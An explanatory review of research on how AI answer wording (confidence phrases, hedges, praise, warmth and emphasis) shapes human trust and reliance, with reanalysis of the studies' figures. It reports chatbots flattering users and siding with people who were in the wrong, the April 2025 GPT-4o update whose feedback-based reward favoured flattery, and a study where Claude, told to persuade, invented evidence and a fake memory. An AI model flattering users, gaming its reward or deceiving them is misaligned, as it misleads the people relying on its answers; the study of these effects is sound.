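People tend to treat confidence as a sign of competence, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and the second and third showed that confidence affected how knowledgeable an adviser seemed.

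Trusting an answer more because it sounds sure is sensible if speakers are surer when they are right. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, and says "I'm sure" with 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the adviser says "I'm sure" with 42 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 78% of the sure answers are right, compared with 39% of the rest. But if the adviser says "I'm sure" equally often either way, both figures are 60%, and a listener gains nothing by preferring the sure answers. A listener can't tell from a single answer which kind of adviser gave it.

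Not everyone applies the heuristic in the same way. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. An adviser who made several predictions could also seem more expert despite lower average confidence, if that confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. Variation is a sensible cue because someone who is equally sure of everything probably can't tell easy questions from hard ones. A chatbot that states every answer in the same tone doesn't give readers this cue.

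### When the opening phrase is the only clue

In some experiments on AI answers, participants see little more than a phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people would rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question, depending on how the answer began.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
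| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be a difference of four judgements, but the gap between "I'm not sure" and "I'm sure" is far too large to be due to chance.

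Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task to compare languages. They recruited 45 English speakers who also spoke French, 45 who also spoke German and 45 who also spoke Japanese. Each participant saw 60 difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", half in English and half in their other language. Below each question, they saw the start of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", without the answer. They chose whether to use the AI's response or look up the answer later.

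The researchers also measured how often such phrases accompany wrong answers. They had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each language, and asked for an expression of certainty or doubt in every reply. They did this in Mandarin too, but left it out of the test with people because the models produced hardly any hedges in it. The table compares error rates for replies with a strong certainty phrase and for the whole test. (The whole-test rates follow from the accuracy figures that Rathi and colleagues report.)

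| | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People relied on a strong phrase | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong when it used one | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o wrong on the whole test | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B wrong when it used one | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B wrong on the whole test | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

For the smaller Llama model, a phrase like "I'm confident it is" was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. GPT-4o's strong phrases were somewhat informative. However, it included a phrase, as instructed, on only 29% of the English questions, so its two English rows may not cover comparable questions.

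Whether people relied too much therefore depends on the model, and participants had no way of knowing which one they were dealing with. They accepted two-thirds of the strong English phrases, which was hardly excessive for GPT-4o, since it was right 89% of the time when it used one. The smaller Llama model's strongly worded answers in Japanese were mostly wrong, and participants would have accepted most of them.

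Participants relied more on Japanese phrases of every strength, including hedges, than on English ones. A likely explanation is that Japanese speakers routinely say "I think" or "maybe", which makes a hedge weaker evidence of doubt. A difference in temperament between two groups can't explain the result, because the same people judged both languages. But the experiment included only five strong and five weak phrases per language, so the choice of phrases may explain some of the difference.

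Rathi and colleagues calculate "overreliance risk" by multiplying reliance on strong phrases by the error rate. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English, 9.6% in German and 11.7% in Japanese, so they conclude that the risk is highest in Japanese. However, these figures cover only answers that contain a strong phrase. GPT-4o used strong phrases in 53% of its German answers but at most 41% of its Japanese ones, since 59% of the Japanese answers had a hedge. Multiplying by these shares gives a risk of about 5.1% across all German answers and at most 4.8% across all Japanese ones, which reverses the order of the two languages. This correction still leaves out people who rely on wrong answers with weaker phrases.

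### Why a plain statement already sounds sure

Rathi and colleagues included five plain openings per language, such as "The answer is". They report that people rely on plain statements even more than on statements with a certainty marker.

Adding "definitely" to a statement can raise a doubt that the listener didn't have. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has adequate evidence for what they assert, as Grice's maxims require, so a statement sounds reliable without such a marker. "It must be raining" suggests that the speaker has seen someone come in with a wet umbrella, while "It's raining" suggests that they have looked outside. Similarly, saying "I'm sure it's Lilongwe" instead of "The answer is Lilongwe" presents the answer as somebody's opinion rather than a fact.

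Chatbots seldom express confidence in words unless asked, according to earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite. A typical wrong answer therefore sounds sure without containing any words of certainty that an editor could delete. Counting such words will miss most of the confidence readers perceive, and removing them might even make an answer more convincing.

### Medical answers that begin "I'm not sure, but"

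In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Of the participants, 114 worked without AI, and the rest also saw full replies from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these replies almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

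For one group, every reply began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, half the replies began with a hedge instead, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each reply was identical.

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
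| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |

(People without AI "agreed" when their answer happened to match the reply they hadn't seen.)

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly lowered agreement and confidence, and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had smaller effects that were not significant. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of these three measures, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged replies and 84.7% of unhedged replies, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

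The wording clearly affected whether people wanted to use the system. On a five-point scale, their willingness averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. People may be warier of the whole system when it says "I'm not sure" than when it says "It's not clear", which attributes the doubt to the evidence. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed ratings of how competent, honest or human the system seemed, although Kim and colleagues had considered that expressing doubt might make a system seem more human and so increase trust.

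### Less trust, or better-placed trust?

Hedging can lower users' trust without making them more accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of its plain answers and 60% of its hedged ones. If the chatbot hedges 30 answers, the user's accuracy depends on which ones it hedges.

| Where the 30 hedges fall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
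| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hedges at all | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| At random | 56.7 | 24.3 | 70% |
| 10 on right answers, 20 on wrong | 60 | 21 | 74% |
| All on wrong answers | 63 | 18 | 78% |

In every case with hedges, the user accepts 81 answers instead of 90, so an experiment that measured only acceptance would show the same effect each time. But when the hedges are placed at random, the user rejects the same proportion of right and wrong answers, so the accepted answers are no more reliable than before.

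Kim and colleagues placed hedges without regard to whether a reply was right, but accuracy still rose in the group that saw first-person hedges. Exactly half of the replies were wrong, so agreement with right and wrong replies can be roughly calculated from average agreement and accuracy. Agreement with wrong replies fell from about 67% to 52%, while agreement with right ones stayed at 95% or above. The researchers also attribute the gain to less reliance on wrong replies, based on an exploratory analysis.

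Participants couldn't have learned from the hedges which replies were wrong, so they must have found out some other way, and many probably checked. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the questions with a hedged reply and 23% of those with an unhedged one. A search can show whether a reply is right even if the hedge that prompted it was random. However, participants were hardly more accurate on questions with hedged replies (75.7%) than on those with unhedged ones (73.6%), which suggests that a few hedges also made them more careful with the other replies.

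Participants in this experiment also had an unusually good alternative to trusting the AI. People who worked without it answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, while the AI was right only half the time, so anything that made participants rely on the AI less was likely to help them.

### What the model knows and what readers can tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's own confidence, measured from token probabilities that the readers never saw. The 301 participants each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

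In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model that wrote the answer | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models had useful information about which of their answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it. The data did not confirm that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did any better.

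Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because of the study's design. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the two models got only about half of them right. Someone who knew that chatbots usually do better than this on exams would have overestimated them here. The design does not explain the gap in AUROC as easily, because readers and models were judging the same kinds of questions.

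In the second experiment, the models had to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to explain the answer at length, briefly or not at all. Another 179 people read the results. Their confidence rose with each step up in expressed certainty, for all three models. The Bayes factors were above 100, meaning that the data were more than 100 times as probable if the wording made a difference as if it didn't. (A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size.)

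People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a statement of certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, with moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

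A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer and argue just as fluently against a right one, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that an answer is right. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity immediately after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some readers of the doubtful versions therefore saw a bad argument as well as a hedge, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the wording.

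Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the cases where a reader happened to see "not sure" with a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" with a medium-confidence one, or "sure" with a high-confidence one. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

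But people's answers did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants had to pick an answer after reading the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They had learned when to doubt the model, but didn't know what to answer instead. Kim's participants could look things up, which probably explains why even randomly placed hedges helped them more than well-placed hedges helped the participants in this study.

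### Flaws in a confident argument

A confident tone might also make people read an argument less critically. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing 800 people one moral situation each, in a picture and a short text. Each person also saw step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4V and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail).

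The researchers varied the tone by changing a few words. The hedged version used words like "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
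| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone, a statistically significant difference. The type of error mattered much more than the tone. People reported an error in 69% of the arguments with a contradiction but only 39% of those with a missing step.

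Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny. The averages in the table don't clearly show this, because they seem to include the sound arguments. People reported errors in about 58% of the flawed arguments on average, which is higher than the figure for any tone, and in 15.5% of the sound ones. So part of the drop in reported errors under a confident tone could come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was largest for missing steps, so part of the drop probably does come from real errors that people overlooked.

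Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, but a confident tone could still have a small effect by leading more people to miss errors. Among people who read flawed arguments, those who missed the error rated their trust 1.13 points higher than those who caught it. If a confident tone led ten more people in a hundred to miss an error, average trust would rise by only about 0.11 points. The observed difference between the hedged and confident versions was 0.14 points, well within the margin of error.

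### How much the task matters

The size of these effects varies widely. Changing "I'm not sure" to "I'm sure" raised reliance from 4% to 88% in the trivia task. First-person hedges lowered agreement by six percentage points in the medical task, and tone made no measurable difference to agreement with moral verdicts. Wording may matter less when people have other ways to judge an answer. In the trivia task they had only the phrase, in the medical task they could read an answer and search the web, and most people already have their own opinions on moral questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including how often a hedge appeared and what counted as relying on the AI.

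If this is true, everyday effects will depend on why someone is using a chatbot. A person who asks about an unfamiliar subject and doesn't intend to check the answer is in much the same position as the trivia players. Trust is also only one influence on what people do with an answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count confident tone among the causes of overreliance, but point out that people also rely on AI to save time or effort.

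The answers in these experiments came from models released between 2022 and 2024, except for phrases the researchers wrote. The models' age probably has little effect on how people interpret "I'm not sure", but it affects how often checking a hedged answer reveals an error. Half of the medical replies were wrong, so a participant who checked two hedged replies would find one error on average. If a newer model is wrong 5% of the time and still hedges at random, the participant would have to check twenty hedged replies to find one error on average.

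## What do praise and enthusiasm do to trust?

Effusive answers can praise the user's question, work or decisions, or express excitement about the subject. A Hindustan Times column from October 2026 complains about bots that praise people "for choosing an appointment slot", a decision that hardly anyone could get wrong. One column doesn't show how common such praise is.

### When a compliment is evidence

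All three kinds of effusive language can be informative when they come from the right person. If a lecturer says "good question", the student may conclude that the answer isn't obvious. An editor's praise is evidence that an article is good, and a guide's excitement about a museum is evidence that it is worth the entry fee. But as with an adviser's "I'm sure", these reactions are informative only if the speaker would have reacted differently to a worse question, article or museum.

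Bayes' rule shows how much a compliment should change a reader's mind:

odds that the work is good, given praise = odds before × P(praise if good) / P(praise if bad)

Suppose one essay in four is good. If a teacher praises 80% of good essays and 10% of bad ones, an essay the teacher praises has a 73% chance of being good. If a chatbot praises 95% of both, the chance stays at 25%. Users rarely know how much more often a chatbot praises good work than bad, because they see only the praise for their own work. They can get a rough idea by submitting a deliberately bad draft in a new conversation.

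*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) classifies excessive praise by whether it targets the person, the process or the outcome. Most of the excessive praise was for outcomes, meaning the models exaggerated the quality of what users had contributed. This can easily mislead users, who might, for example, send off a weak job application after a chatbot calls it outstanding.

The paper also distinguishes praising users from agreeing with their position. A reply can do one without the other, as in "That's a brilliant argument, but the conclusion is wrong" or "Yes, that's right." Researchers use "sycophancy" for both, so an experiment on sycophancy may reveal little about praise.

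### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the updated model "overly flattering or agreeable". A user on the company's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

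The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can have this effect even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose the main signal takes one point off an answer for flattery, while the thumbs data adds two. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the answer's score by 0.4 points (−0.8 + 0.4). At 60%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points (−0.6 + 0.8). These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

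OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

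Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, which describes its explanation as an early assessment. Neither gives how often the model flattered people before or after the update. Because OpenAI released several changes together, it's impossible to tell from the accounts how much the thumbs data contributed.

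We also don't know why the trial users liked a model that drew so many complaints. People may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it with repetition. OpenAI's statement in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback supports this explanation. But the average ratings could also have hidden a minority who disliked the flattery from the start. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know whether the same people's ratings fell over time, and OpenAI hasn't published that.

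### A chatbot that takes your side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people respond when a chatbot sides with them in a conflict (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026; preprint October 2025). They define sycophancy as excessive agreement, flattery or validation, but their experiments mainly varied whether the AI approved of what the user had done.

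The researchers first measured how often 11 models approve of users' actions. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o sided with them and praised their intention to clean up as "commendable". The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home.

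In the paper's headline result, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because 49 is the average of the results for the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47).

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how much the approving version changed their ratings on seven-point scales. (The second experiment, which varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, had similar results.)

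| Rating | First experiment (imagined dispute) | Third experiment (own conflict) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Approval made people trust the AI more, but it had a larger effect on how they judged themselves. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. A developer who chose between the two versions by users' ratings would pick the approving one, which made people less likely to apologise.

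That is clearly bad in the imagined disputes, where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. It is less clearly bad in the real conflicts, because the chatbot heard only one side and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so part of the difference in trust may come from people disliking criticism, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

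The first experiment also compared replies written in a warm, informal style with replies in a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. But approval raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.57 points less in the warm style than in the neutral one. This result is only just significant, but it suggests that approval may seem less sincere in a very warm tone.

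### Warm models make more mistakes

A friendly tone can also come with less accurate answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The warm style included empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, so it was broader than enthusiasm.

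The researchers tested each model before and after this training on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, after allowing for differences between models and tests. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the average for every test is below 10.

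The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, most models dismiss the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack, while a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

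Any extra training might have damaged the models, so the researchers also trained three of them on "cold" rewrites of the same replies, which were direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without any extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

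This is good evidence that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, though not that it always does. Ibrahim and colleagues became more cautious about this themselves. They titled their July 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, but wrote in the *Nature* version that warmth "can" reduce accuracy. They didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more. If users did, they were putting more trust in less reliable answers.

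### When enthusiasm puts people off

In 2026, several news reports wrongly described a Northeastern University study as showing that people dislike enthusiastic chatbots. For example, 24tv.ua's *Постійний ентузіазм дратує користувачів* ("Constant enthusiasm irritates users") claims that always-enthusiastic chatbots got the worst results, which the paper doesn't show.

In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), 150 people in the United States spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had three versions, with low, medium or high levels of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* (2026) gives each version's answer to a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. The low version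 briefly suggested a Broadway show or the Museum of Modern Art, while the high version began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
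| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Likeability (1–5, median) | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 |

The medium version had the highest rating on all six measures, and the low version had the lowest on all but intelligence. The medium version rated significantly higher than the low version on every measure, but significantly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability. The high and low versions did not differ significantly on any measure.

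Enthusiasm might reduce trust, but the study doesn't show that it does. Rahman and Desai recruited only enough people to detect differences of about one standard deviation. The difference in trust between the medium and high versions was about a quarter of that, so it could be real and still not reach significance.

It is also hard to say how much of any difference came from enthusiasm, because all five traits changed together. The low version was less agreeable and less emotionally stable as well as less excitable. The medium version still included promotional language, such as "an unforgettable theatrical experience" on Broadway, so participants liked some of this language, or at least didn't mind it.

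The evidence that people prefer a chatbot like themselves is weaker than press reports suggest. Participants whose personality scores were closer to the chatbot's settings rated it higher on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But most people's scores were closest to the medium version, which was also the most popular, so this pattern could appear even if nobody cared about similarity. When Rahman and Desai controlled for which version people had used, similarity explained only an additional 1% to 2.5% of the variation in the five ratings they give figures for. Only the result for trust was borderline significant.

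There is better evidence that people prefer a chatbot that shares their opinions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested this with 1,000 people, who consistently preferred assistants that agreed with them and found those assistants more trustworthy. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who also studied agreement.

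### What the ratings measured

Cheng's participants trusted the more sycophantic AI, while Rahman and Desai's participants found the most exuberant AI less likeable than the moderately exuberant one. These results are compatible because Cheng's experiment changed what the AI said about the user, while Rahman and Desai's changed the AI's manner.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral, and whether it agreed with the user, in an experiment with 224 people. Agreeing made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust, but it made the complimentary one seem less authentic and lowered trust. Compliments also gave users more of a sense of talking to someone, which raised trust. So a compliment can raise or lower trust, depending on what else the chatbot says. This may also be why people in Bharadwaj's tests chose the sycophantic answer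 only about half the time.

The studies also measured different kinds of approval. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and Rahman and Desai's questionnaire rates a ten-minute session. Neither shows whether someone will still want that tone after a month. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the AI again, but people may not know how quickly they will tire of compliments. The GPT-4o episode suggests that first impressions can mislead, but it is weak evidence because there is no data on individual users.

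Records of long conversations don't settle this either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot's messages in such logs attributed grand significance to the user. In one, the chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The praise didn't drive these users away, but anyone it did drive away early would be unlikely to appear in a study of delusional spirals. The figure also doesn't show how often chatbots write this way in ordinary conversations.

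Trust in a chatbot is also different from belief in a particular claim. A user may enjoy the compliment "What a brilliant question!" or find it irritating without changing how much they believe the date that follows. Researchers could measure the compliment's effect on belief by showing people the same right and wrong answers with and without it, and asking how likely each answer is to be right. None of these experiments did that. Cheng and colleagues came closest by measuring whether people accepted the AI's judgement of their own behaviour. The approving replies convinced people about equally well in a warm or a neutral style.

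Some of the approval may have worked because people didn't recognise it as flattery. Participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Users have more reason to suspect an exuberant compliment than a calm "you did nothing wrong", which can pass for an independent opinion.

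## Does emphasis persuade, and do users learn to discount it?

How much weight a reader should give "this is crucial" depends on how freely the writer uses it. A useful measure is the phrase's likelihood ratio, which is the share of important points the writer applies it to divided by the share of unimportant points. The same ratio determined how much an essay's author could learn from a teacher's compliment.

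Suppose an answer makes ten points, two of which matter. A writer who uses emphasis sparingly marks those two as crucial, along with one of the other eight, so a marked point has a 2/3 chance of mattering. A writer who uses emphasis heavily marks the same two, along with seven of the other eight. A marked point then has a 2/9 chance of mattering, barely above the 1/5 chance that any point had before the reader saw the marks.

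The table's last column shows how this affects a reader who has time for only two points and picks them at random from the marked ones.

| Points the writer marks | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a marked point matters | Important points among the two chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both important ones and 1 other | 8 | 67% | 1.33 |
| Both important ones and 4 others | 2 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Both important ones and 7 others | 1.14 | 22% | 0.44 |
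| All ten | 1 | 20% | 0.40 |

A well-calibrated reader would therefore nearly ignore the marks of emphasis from the writer who overuses them, including the two that are deserved. A stated reason doesn't lose its value in this way, because the reader can judge it without knowing the writer's habits.

Readers can discount claims of importance without finding out which points mattered. If nine points out of ten are marked as important, and the reader thinks only about two can be, at most two of the nine marks are deserved. Users can't judge certainty markers this way, because a chatbot that sounds sure of nine answers in ten may be right about nine in ten. They have to find out which answers were wrong. In principle, people should therefore learn to discount "crucial" faster than "definitely", but the experiments on learning deal almost entirely with confidence.

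### Claude against paid persuaders

In the persuasion experiment by Liu and colleagues, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, so they were a tougher comparison for Claude than unpaid volunteers would have been.

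Every question had two possible answers. For about half of the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

One question asked whether the Beagle was the ship on which Darwin made his scientific voyage. Claude and a human persuader, each arguing for "false", both sounded sure and invented evidence. Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour, that people mix up the ships because he wrote about beagles, and that it remembered this from "my history of science class". The human said the ship was the Terrier and claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain.

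| | Claude | Human persuaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz takers agreed, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Agreed when the persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Agreed when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Quiz takers' accuracy after right arguments | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Quiz takers' accuracy after wrong arguments | 55.1% | 62.4% |

All three differences in agreement were statistically significant. But agreement overstates persuasion, because someone who already knows about the Beagle will agree with a truthful persuader anyway. A quiz taker who ignored every message would still agree with about half of them. Accuracy is a better measure because it can be compared with the 70.2% scored by people who worked alone. Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than that when Claude argued for right answers, and 15 points lower when it argued for wrong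 ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

A second study compared DeepSeek V3 with the human persuaders from the first. On the question types that both studies included, DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% agreement compared with 28.2%). So an AI isn't always more persuasive than a motivated human, but both models were better than people at misleading others.

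Claude's instructions may partly explain the conviction in its messages. The prompt told it to convince its partner, allowed it to lie and forbade disclaimers, whereas a chatbot answering an ordinary question has no such instructions. The model dates from October 2024, so the size of its advantage is a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Did the emphatic words do the persuading?

Liu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis to explain Claude's advantage. They first estimated how much more of a feature, such as maximizers, Claude's messages contained than people's did. They then estimated how much agreement rose with that feature when the type of persuader stayed the same. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the advantage that the feature might explain. The table shows the results when the analysis included several features at once.

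| Feature | Claude compared with human persuaders | Contribution to Claude's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizers, such as "absolutely" | 0.15 more per 100 words | 1.4 points |
| Boosters in Quirk's sense, such as "deeply" | 0.46 fewer per 100 words | 0.3 points (not significant) |
| Hedges | 0.60 fewer per 100 words | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Length | About 620 more words over the quiz | 4.8 points (not significant) |

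The study is weak evidence that emphatic wording persuades, although maximizers were the only feature with a significant contribution.

The estimate for length is more than three times as large as the one for maximizers. It is not statistically significant because it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.9 points. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and human persuaders wrote about 14. Longer messages have room for more arguments, and the data do not rule out that these arguments accounted for most of the persuasion.

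The maximizers also seem too rare to have had much effect by themselves. Claude wrote roughly 700 words per quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words comes to about one additional "absolutely" in ten conversations. To add 1.4 points to average agreement, that word would have to raise agreement by about 13 points in the conversation where it appeared, but Claude's entire advantage over people was less than 8 points. More likely, maximizers tend to accompany something else that persuades, such as a more forceful argument, a possibility Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

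Agreement could also have led persuaders to say "absolutely". These were live conversations, and the word is a natural reply to someone who has just agreed. If persuaders used it more with partners who had already been persuaded, it would predict agreement without causing it.

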